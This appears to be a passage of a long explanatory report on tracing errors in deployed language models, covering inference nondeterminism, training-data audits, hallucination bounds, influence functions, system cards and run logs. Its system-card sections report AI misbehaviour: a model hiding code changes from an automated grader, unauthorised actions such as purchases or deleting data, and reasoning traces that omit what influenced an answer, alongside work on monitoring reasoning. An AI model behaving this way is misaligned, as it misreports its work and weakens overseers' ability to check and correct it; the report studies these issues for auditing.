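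To test this, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

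Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three types of GPU. Depending on the model and test, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least one of them. They predicted how often this happens with the formula for the chance of at least one error in a long trace, 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ, where p is now the chance that rounding changes a given token and L is the number of tokens. Long reasoning traces almost never match because the chance of divergence grows with length. If p were 0.1%, for example, a 2,000-token answer would have an 86% chance of diverging.

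Two outputs can differ and both be correct, as when one says "Queens" and the other says "New York City", since Queens is in New York City. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted how often the final answer changes. They ran two models on SGLang, another serving program, and gave them 1,319 school-level maths problems at three levels of load.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
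| Problems where the text changed with load | 790 | 484 |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.7–94.0% | 94.6–94.9% |

For 2.5% of the problems, the Qwen model's answer depended on how busy the server was, a difference that did not show in its accuracy. If a bank's loan model behaved the same way, the same application under the same policy might get different decisions at quiet and busy times.

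### What configuration records would catch

An operator might argue that good version control would deal with all of these faults. It could record the versions of the weights, serving software, compiler, prompt template and system prompt used for each request, along with the sampling settings and hardware. If answers got worse, engineers could look up what had changed.

This works well for Anthropic's two decisions in spring 2026. The record would show the lower effort setting from 4 March and the new prompt line from 16 April, and engineers could test each against the previous version. It would also catch a problem that Cooper and colleagues found. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so tests that ran past midnight unintentionally used different prompts. This produced differences on up to 37.6% of problems, which looked like an effect of the hardware. People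 also reported odd benchmark scores for one of Moonshot's models, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to the wrong sampling settings.

A record of the intended configuration would not have helped with the misrouted requests or the deleted reasoning, because the software wasn't doing what Anthropic intended. The operator would need to record what happened to each request, including which servers handled it, which would show the routing error. In the deletion bug, the software sent an instruction to discard old reasoning with every request after the break. A complete log would contain the evidence, but someone would still have to know that the instruction should appear only once.

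Configuration records help least with the compiler bug, because a good response and a bad one could come from the same versions and settings. The records would at least narrow the search to requests made after the late-August deployment. But Anthropic could date its deployments and still had no clear way to connect the complaints with particular changes.

Xin and colleagues' notation makes the gap precise. They write a model's output as

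y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s is the random seed, M is the model's code and weights, D is the deployment (such as the serving program and the type of GPU), and T is the set of values that the operator fixes in advance. A configuration record, kept with the prompt and seed, can cover all of these. B is the state of the batch, including which other requests are running and how much of the prompt is already cached. It changes from moment to moment with other people's traffic.

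Engineers can remove B's influence on the output instead of trying to record B. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a tractable engineering problem and asks which parts of the pipeline need it, and with what trade-offs. Thinking Machines Lab's first repeatable version took 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and an improved version took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output could cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators mostly reserve the method for debugging and verification. Xin and colleagues have since brought the delay per token to within 4–17% of normal. But *Vosti* (2026) points out that making the chips always add in the same order doesn't help if the scheduler or cache gives them a different input.

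Repeatability would help an investigator rerun a disputed case, but it doesn't make the answer right. If the software always leaves out the same marker, the model can make the same mistake every time. To find such a fault, an investigator has to compare the system with one that works. Moonshot found widespread differences between its own service and those of other companies that host its models, and it now publishes tests for these hosts. One test uses long maths answers to expose cache bugs and loss of precision that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

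A service can differ from the reference system without being faulty. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services running Llama 3.1 8B and found that some diverged from its reference much more than others. The cause could be a harmless difference in how a service formats conversations, or a loss of quality from heavy *quantisation*, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. The software developer Simon Willison has observed that even when a host discloses its quantisation, users may not have enough information to predict how well the model will perform. Comparison tests are also better at finding faults that affect most requests, such as the missing marker in vLLM, than rarer ones, such as a routing error that at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred.

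## What data lineage and training-data audits can and cannot show

Comparing two services that run the same weights won't reveal a mistake that the model learned in training, because both services have it. An investigator who suspects such a mistake has to examine the training data, where auditors have found serious problems.

### What audits have found

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 44 collections, containing 1,858 text datasets, that developers use for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make a model follow instructions). Experts in law and AI helped trace each dataset's sources, licence and conditions of use. They found that AI developers increasingly rely on software licences for their data. They also released a tool that generates a provenance card for a set of data, so a company can check the conditions before training a model.

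The audit of LAION-5B led to the dataset going offline in December 2023. LAION's researchers had compiled its 5.86 billion image-caption pairs by collecting image links and their attached descriptions from web pages. Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, found the child sexual abuse images behind the 2023 scandal partly by using hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, so an auditor can compare it with the codes of known illegal images without opening the file. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that he identified thousands of abuse images, while *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) gives the figure as over a thousand.

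LAION later released a cleaned version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION and its partners compared the links and images with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal content and removed 2,236 links. This method works well for material that someone has already identified, but it can't detect new images. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), an audit of hateful content in two LAION collections, cites a finding that nearly 30% of the pairs in the English-language part of LAION-5B were duplicates.

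Auditors can also look for mislabelled examples by asking several people to relabel a sample, or by training a classifier and checking by hand the examples where it strongly disagrees with the existing label. If they suspect *poisoning*, where an attacker plants examples to change a model's behaviour, they can look for unusual phrases that repeatedly appear with the same response. Lineage then helps them find which source supplied the examples and which models trained on them. Worth and colleagues note that after the LAION-5B scandal, poor documentation made it hard to establish which other models had used the dataset.

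Auditors look for leaked test questions by searching the training set for long runs of words that also appear in the test. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that many common benchmarks have a high percentage of leaked questions. It also cites a study in which reworded questions escaped this search and still affected test performance.

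Outsiders can rarely do any of this, because developers disclose so little. Worth and colleagues could identify 25 models in their study of AI incidents. For each one, they searched public documents for ten kinds of information about data, such as its size, sources and licences. They found two of the ten on average, and none for nine of the models.

### Whether error-free data would be enough

If a developer used complete records to remove every false statement from the training data, the resulting model could still be expected to make errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

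The proof is about *base models*, which have learned to predict text from a large collection but haven't yet been trained further as assistants. A base model could avoid errors by copying out random passages from error-free data, or by always answering "I don't know". But it would then be a poor model of the language in the data, and pretraining (the first stage of training) rewards a model for matching that language.

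Kalai and colleagues connect generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In the judging task, half of the examples come from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as rejected otherwise. Let err be the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv the share of judgments it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). Then

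err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The third, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little probability overall could improve its training score just by rescaling that probability.

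The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. Each error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice that share. For valid statements that the model wrongly rejects, the proof relies on calibration. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements about the same total probability as the training distribution does. The valid ones among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the remainder goes to errors.

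A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model must state someone's birthday, which is not in its training data, and is not allowed to answer "I don't know". One date is valid and 364 are errors. The model has no information about the date, so it gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects all of them. It is right about the errors and wrong about the true date, which makes up half of the judging task, so err_iiv is 1/2. Since the model accepts no dates, δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

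### Facts that appear only once

Real training data includes some people's birthdays and leaves out others. For facts of this kind, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues give a second bound. It uses the *singleton rate*, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training examples, divided by the total number of examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

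where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has (364 for birthdays). In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The other terms weaken the guarantee somewhat. With perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum of about 18% for 100 million training examples and less than 8% for one million.

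The number of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how many are missing from it, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that don't appear at all. The estimate uses facts the model did see, even though it may have memorised them.

This gives auditors something useful to measure even when the data contains no false statements. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes the result as a way to estimate hallucination rates from simple statistics of the training data, provided the model is calibrated well enough. It also cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing the proportion of training data that was new changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicts.

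In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that removing errors from the training data and adding examples of "I don't know" would not resolve most hallucinations.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer questions using a fixed database and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. Training after the base stage can move a model toward this behavior.

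Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining hallucinations largely on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They note that on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Developers who choose between models by accuracy would favour the one that guesses, and someone who inspected only the training documents wouldn't learn of that choice.

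Models also make errors for reasons other than a high singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The task was harder for V3 because it received the word as tokens, perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that R1 is simply better at this task. If they are right, an audit of the data would reveal little about which model could count the letters.

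The definition of an error also differs between results. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala proved a version of the singleton result. *Innovation* (2026) observes that "fact" in that framework means a statement that the source documents could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 bound lets the user decide which statements are valid, as long as the training distribution contains no invalid ones.

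The main limitation for an investigator is that both bounds give only a minimum error rate over many answers. They don't identify the wrong answers or explain how the model produced any one of them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. A gap in the model's knowledge probably explains the error, but because the three answers differed, the model apparently made up a date each time rather than repeating one false date it had learned.

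Accurate training data can contribute to a mistake. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work by McKenna and colleagues in which models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a premise. The models sometimes relied on whether the conclusion appeared in their training data instead of on the premise. An auditor could confirm that the conclusion was true and well sourced and still have no explanation for the invalid inference.

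### Tracing an answer back to the data

An investigator can start with a particular answer and try to find the training documents that led to it, rather than inspect the whole training set. *TRAK* (2023) calls one form of this *fact tracing*, finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. In the benchmark it uses, researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts and select the facts that the model gets right only afterwards. A tracing method then has to find the abstracts that express each fact. The task is well defined because each fact appears in at least one abstract.

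A simple way to trace a model's answer to its training data is to search the data for the answer's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published all their training data. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents totaling 4.6 trillion tokens. The system's index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so the system can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and displays up to ten documents for each. This takes 4.5 seconds on average for an answer of about 450 tokens.

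Liu and colleagues show that matching a model's output to its training data can help with checking facts. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open a training document with the same words and judge whether the source was reliable. In another example, a calculation in OLMo's correct answer to a competition problem appeared word for word in its training data. But they warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer and isn't evidence that the answer is right.

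Exact matching also fails when a model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the code into short fragments that occur in many documents, and the true source no longer ranked first. Faulty reasoning can be just as hard to trace, because each of its phrases may be common and correct elsewhere.

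*Influence functions* address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how a model's answer would change if a certain document had counted for slightly more or less in training. The only exact way to find out what a document contributed is to remove it and train the model again, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues use this approximation:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

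θ stands for the model's weights. ∇L(x, θ) describes how the model's prediction error on the document changes as the weights change, and ∇f(θ) does the same for a measure of the answer's likelihood. H describes how sharply the overall training error curves around the current weights, which determines how far the weights would move. The influence is large when training on the document would change the weights in a way that makes the answer much more or less likely.

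Even with this approximation, ranking the whole training set by its influence on a single answer would take about as much computation as training the model did. H is also too large to calculate for models with billions of weights, so Ruis and colleagues estimate it with further simplifications, such as treating the layers as independent. They checked the method on a fine-tuned model by removing the documents with high influence and training again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

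### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation, and the models wrote out their reasoning.

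For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Absence from the data doesn't explain the difference. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents elsewhere in the sample that contained the result of at least one reasoning step, but those documents had little influence.

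The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often showed how to do a similar calculation. For the questions about slopes, these included computer code and textbook-style problems with the general formula. A document that influenced the model's reasoning on one slope question tended to have a similar influence on slope questions with different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent among the factual questions.

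Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual recall, and the level of influence varied less from question to question, which suggests that the models drew on a more general set of documents when reasoning. But for the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly bigger share of the total influence in reasoning than in factual recall, so the results don't support a simple split in which reasoning draws on many documents and recall on few. Ruis and colleagues say the difference in share could be noise. They also suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it.

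Their sample contained 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so it could have missed the documents that most influenced the models' reasoning. They consider this unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant to the calculations. They also chose types of mathematical question that the models got right at least 80% of the time, so the results are good evidence about how these models learned to do simple mathematics, but only indirect evidence about where their mistakes come from.

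### Why there may be no record to correct

If a model repeats a false date from a web page, an auditor can find the page, and the developer can correct the date before the next round of training. A reasoning mistake may be influenced by so many documents that changing any one of them makes almost no difference.

A document with an influence score of 1 raises the logarithm of the answer's probability by 1, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of making a faulty step, and several thousand documents each have an influence of 0.001 on that step. Removing one of them would lower the chance to about 9.99%. To halve it, the developer would have to remove about 700 documents and retrain the model, assuming their effects add up.

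There may also be nothing wrong with any of those documents. A page that teaches how to add a column of figures might make a model slightly more likely to include a figure it should have left out, but it would also help with every sum in which all the figures count. Ruis and colleagues found that documents often have a similar influence on all questions of the same type, so removing the page could do more harm than good.

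A developer can still use this kind of evidence to improve the training data as a whole. Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on good demonstrations of procedures rather than try to cover every case. If a model often ignores exceptions to a rule, for example, the developer might add worked examples that include exceptions.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose extending lineage forward from the source data, through inference, to the decision, the action and its effects. They call this *decision–action lineage* and set minimum fields for each stage. If someone discovered a fault in a document or model version, an investigator could use the chain to find every decision that depended on it. But a link shows only that the document was an input to the decision.

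In the loan case, lineage could show that the bank's current policy and the applicant's correct figures reached the model unchanged, which would rule out an outdated policy or a corrupted application. It would not show that the model then counted a car loan it should have left out.

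## What model cards and system cards can and cannot show

In the loan case, lineage can rule out the policy document and the applicant's figures as sources of the error, which leaves the model. The bank will want to know how often this model makes such mistakes. Developers publish error rates of that kind in model cards and, for large deployed systems, in system cards.

### From two pages to over two hundred

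In the template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, developers start with basic details such as the model's version. Developers also describe the model's intended uses, data and caveats, explain their metrics, discuss ethical considerations and list factors that might affect how well the model works. For a face detector, these factors could include the camera lens, the lighting and the person's age or skin type. Developers then report results for each factor, with confidence intervals where possible.

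Mitchell and colleagues' sample model card for a smile detector shows why it helps to report results separately for each group. When the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. A company could learn this from the card before using the detector, instead of from complaints. A second sample card compares two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first version did badly on text with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later one did better, so Mitchell and colleagues want developers to update the card with each release.

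Many developers adopted model cards. *What's documented in AI* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

System cards for frontier models are far longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has 232 pages, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. They are longer partly because they describe safeguards, which can differ between two products built on one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model.

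OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, covers health advice, factual errors, resistance to manipulation, unauthorised actions, and how easily a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran some of the tests. OpenAI says little about the training data except that it was diverse and that the company filtered it, partly to reduce personal information.

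Some of the tests resemble real work. OpenAI had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last turn of 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. An automated monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). To test for factual errors, OpenAI used conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a mistake. It warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the results don't represent error rates in normal use.

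Anthropic (2026) summarises its cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 on its Transparency Hub. In one test, Sonnet 5.5 answered factual questions on 41 subjects without looking anything up, and the company counted right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess separately. Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong, which a card that reported only accuracy would not have shown.

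### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 aspects of transparency, from how they build a model to how people later use it. The first edition covered ten companies, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

In the latest assessment, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies averaged 40 out of 100, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a significant decline from the previous year. Stanford HAI's article of the same title reports that xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each and share no information about their training data or their models' risks. The four companies that sell to other businesses disclose much more. They averaged around five times as many points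 as the other nine on the part of the index about how developers build their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 among the models assessed. Their developers have since released newer models, which the paper's scores do not cover.

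Long cards can have gaps too. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages on Opus 4.5, and complains that both companies ran some tests without publishing the results. Mitchell and colleagues foresaw part of this problem when they wrote that a card is only as useful and accurate as its creators are honest, and that outside audits should supplement it.

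More disclosure would help a bank choose a supplier, but even a supplier with a disclosure score of 100 would not have told the bank anything about any particular application the bank had refused.

### Two hundred wrong cases a day

Suppose the bank's model handles 10,000 applications a day, and its card reports 98% accuracy on a test of similar applications. If that rate carries over, the model gets 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 applications wrong every day, but the card doesn't show which 200. Given only the overall rate, each decision has the same 2% chance of being wrong, so staff who recheck 500 at random should expect to find about 10 of the errors.

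The figure of 200 errors a day is uncertain. If the developer tested the model on 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 97.1% to 98.9%, or roughly 110 to 290 errors a day. A difference between the test cases and the bank's applicants can change the figure even more. Suppose the model gets 99% of ordinary applications right, but only 79% of those that include a debt with fewer than 10 payments left. If 5% of the test cases include such a debt, the overall accuracy is 98%. If 30% of the bank's applicants have one, accuracy falls to 93%, and the model makes 700 errors a day.

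Mitchell and colleagues asked for separate results for different kinds of case, which would help here. The bank could see that 630 of its 700 errors are probably among the 3,000 applications with a short debt, and have staff recheck all 3,000. The staff would also recheck 2,370 correct decisions, and would miss the 70 errors among the other 7,000.

A developer could divide the cases into smaller groups and narrow the search further. But the card can't report on an application submitted after the developer wrote it, because the developer couldn't have tested that application. Even a test of the same application might not show whether the model handled it correctly in use, since a model that samples its tokens at random can get it right in one run and wrong in the next.

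### The settings behind a result

A test result holds for the settings the developer used. Anthropic tests some behaviour both through its API without added instructions and on claude.ai, where the model follows the company's system prompt. Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view when answering political questions 41.4% of the time through the API and 60.2% of the time on claude.ai. A bank that builds its own product on the API with its own system prompt can't assume that either figure applies.

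The same instruction can also affect two models differently. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. It then added a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The bank therefore couldn't adjust a published rate for its own instructions by applying a standard correction.

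Reasoning effort also matters, and a provider may change it after release, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default in Claude Code in spring 2026. Developers don't test every result at every setting. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with extra parallel computation. OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it thinks the setting could make a material difference, so Pro's customers rely on OpenAI's judgment that the other results still apply.

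A deployer such as a bank adds its own documents, tools and prompt template to the model. It can learn how accurate that combination is only by testing it on its own applications.

### A document with a date

Developers correct their cards after publication. On 22 September, 19 days after the Astra card appeared, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the original runs. Other corrections change the reported settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 first stated that Fable 5 did best on one business simulation at "max" effort, which Anthropic later changed to "high". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the reported token limit for another test from a million to unlimited.

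These change logs are good practice, but they help only deployers who go back to read them. A bank that saved the Astra card on release day and never checked it again still has the wrong health scores in its files.

The model can change too. OpenAI notes that when it compares a new model with older ones, the older models' scores may come from later versions and differ from those it published at launch. A deployer therefore needs the exact version, not just the name, to match a model to a result. A fault in the serving software can also make answers worse without a new version. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent requests to the wrong servers. The results Anthropic had published for Sonnet 4 still correctly described the tests it had run, but they did not reflect the fault.

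### Reporting on the reasoning itself

In system cards, developers can publish *process measures*, which describe how the model reached its answers, alongside counts of right and wrong answers. For example, they can report how often the written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, or how well a monitor can work out from the reasoning what the model did. Some developers now publish such measures.

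In OpenAI's tests of *monitorability*, a second model, called the monitor, answers a question about how Astra carried out a task. In some tests the researchers add a hint to the task, and the monitor judges whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. In others the task, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem, has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor identifies the steps Astra took. OpenAI compares monitors that can read only the reasoning trace, only the actions and final output, or all of these.

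The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. This product is the square of the two rates' geometric mean. A monitor that catches 80% of positives and clears 90% of negatives scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negatives.

OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning traces were less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter traces, some of which were empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when the traces were longer. In some health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers even though the reasons in its trace looked independent of that opinion. Monitors that saw only the actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI had little commercial reason to publish the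 decline, which makes the finding more credible.

The bank could use these results before it buys. If it wants staff to review reasoning traces, it should be wary of settings where the model writes almost nothing, and it might pay for higher effort or choose another model. It could also have its monitor read the model's actions as well as the trace.

The bank can learn less from the score about how much work a monitor would create. If a monitor that catches 80% of wrong decisions and clears 90% of correct ones checked all 10,000 of the day's traces, it would find 160 of the 200 wrong decisions and wrongly flag 980 correct ones. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% has the same score of 0.72, but it would find 180 and wrongly flag 1,960. The bank needs both rates, measured on mistakes like its own, and OpenAI's monitors were checking for other things, such as the influence of a hint.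 A published score comes only from the developer's test runs, so the bank would have to run the monitor on each day's traces to get any list of suspect applications.

Small samples can also make process measures look more precise than they are. In one of OpenAI's comparisons, Astra appeared to do better than Sol mostly because the monitor had missed two of Sol's cases. OpenAI says the difference doesn't seem to be a meaningful improvement. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an Anthropic card, raises two broader problems. A monitor that reads the trace misses any reasoning that never appears there, and agreement among evaluators from the same family as the model may reflect shared assumptions. The second problem also applies to OpenAI's tests, since the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol.

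One of Anthropic's process measures covers how a model reports on finished work. The company gave Sonnet 5.5 records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automated grader, and asked it to summarise the work. The request didn't mention the changes, but the model disclosed them 96.2% of the time. A software company might reasonably decide on that evidence to read the model's summaries first, but it would still have to inspect the code to find any changes they left out.

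## Logs of prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls

A model's summary of its own work can leave things out, so an investigator needs a record that the model didn't write. The software around the model can keep a *run log*, which records the model's inputs and outputs during one run and what each tool did.

### What a good log contains

To reconstruct a run, an investigator needs the exact model version, the full system prompt, the user's input, the retrieved documents and their versions, every tool call with its result, and the output. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a study of how to audit agents by replaying their runs, also fixes the temperature, the tool definitions and the rules for retrying failed calls. Its test environment stores unchangeable copies of the sources and gives each document and passage a permanent identifier. It logs each error, empty result and access denial as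 a separate entry, so an investigator can distinguish a search that found nothing from one that never ran.

A bank may not want copies of confidential files in its logs. Nakrani's audit library can store a document's hash instead of its text. If the bank later retrieves last year's policy from its archive, an investigator can compute that file's hash and check whether the model received the same file. This works only if someone kept the file. The library also depends on the software having recorded events accurately, and anyone who controls the storage could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes in the log. Nakrani suggests regularly publishing the latest hash through an independent timestamping service, which would expose such a change.

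The log should include both the tool call the model wrote and the one the software ran, because they can differ. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In some runs, the software changed one detail of the first call after the model had written it, for example by replacing London with Manchester. If the log included only the model's request, an investigator would think the tool had returned the wrong weather for London.

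### Failures that a log settles

If the bank suspects that its search step supplied an outdated policy, it can check the version number in the log. A changed prompt, such as the one with Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code, is almost as easy to find by comparing logs from before and after the change. However, the comparison won't show whether the new wording made answers worse.

Logs also record tool failures. In one task from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, an agent had to revoke a service account's credential. The tool aborted the operation because a required check of the account's history had failed. The log included the error message, so an evaluator could compare it with the agent's report, which admitted the failure.

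Evaluators can miss many wrong answers without the log. Gurram's altered calls raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs of runs, as measured by a program that checked the logged calls and results. The measured rise was only 2.5 percentage points when three language models judged the same answers against short descriptions of the task. An answer that gives Manchester's temperature instead of London's, for example, can still look plausible.

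### When the tool's own text misleads

A log can be complete and still contain a misleading tool result. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. One search tool returned at most 20 documents. For 1920, it printed "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. An agent that tells the user there are 20 has mostly repeated the tool's mistake, and a reviewer who compares the answer with the log will find no discrepancy.

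Jeffries gave three recent models the same search results in a misleading wording and in a clearer one that disclosed what was missing. 62% of answers about totals made a claim that the evidence didn't support when the wording was misleading, and none did when it was clearer. The clearer wording sometimes also included instructions for handling the new information, so the added facts may not fully explain the improvement.

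Other models, acting as verifiers, then judged whether the tool's text supported a false answer. Across three kinds of omission, they accepted the answer in all 90 trials with the misleading wording and rejected it in all 90 with the clearer wording. In a separate test on false answers that agents had actually written, Jeffries gave the verifiers the missing facts. They still accepted 61% of the answers when he asked whether the answer was supported, but none when he asked whether it was correct.

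Clearer wording hardly reduced one other error. When users asked for the number of a scanned page and the tool's result contained only a document number and a link, agents gave one of these as the scan number in 94% of answers, even when the text labelled the document number as such. A log would expose this as an inference error, because the tool's text was accurate.

An investigator tracing the misleading total would need the tool's settings and its unformatted result as well as the text the model received. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that people seldom rerun a tool to check that an agent worked from the tool's actual output. Gurram reran 10,396 logged calls and reproduced every result, but those tools were simulators built to return the same result for the same request. A live database might have changed since the original call.

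### Retrieved, supporting and used documents

Systems that retrieve documents often cite them in their answers. A reader may take a citation to mean that the system retrieved the document, that the document supports the sentence, and that the model used the document to write the sentence. A retrieval log can confirm the first, and anyone who reads the document can judge the second. Neither the log nor the document shows whether the model used the document, because that depends on the model's computation.

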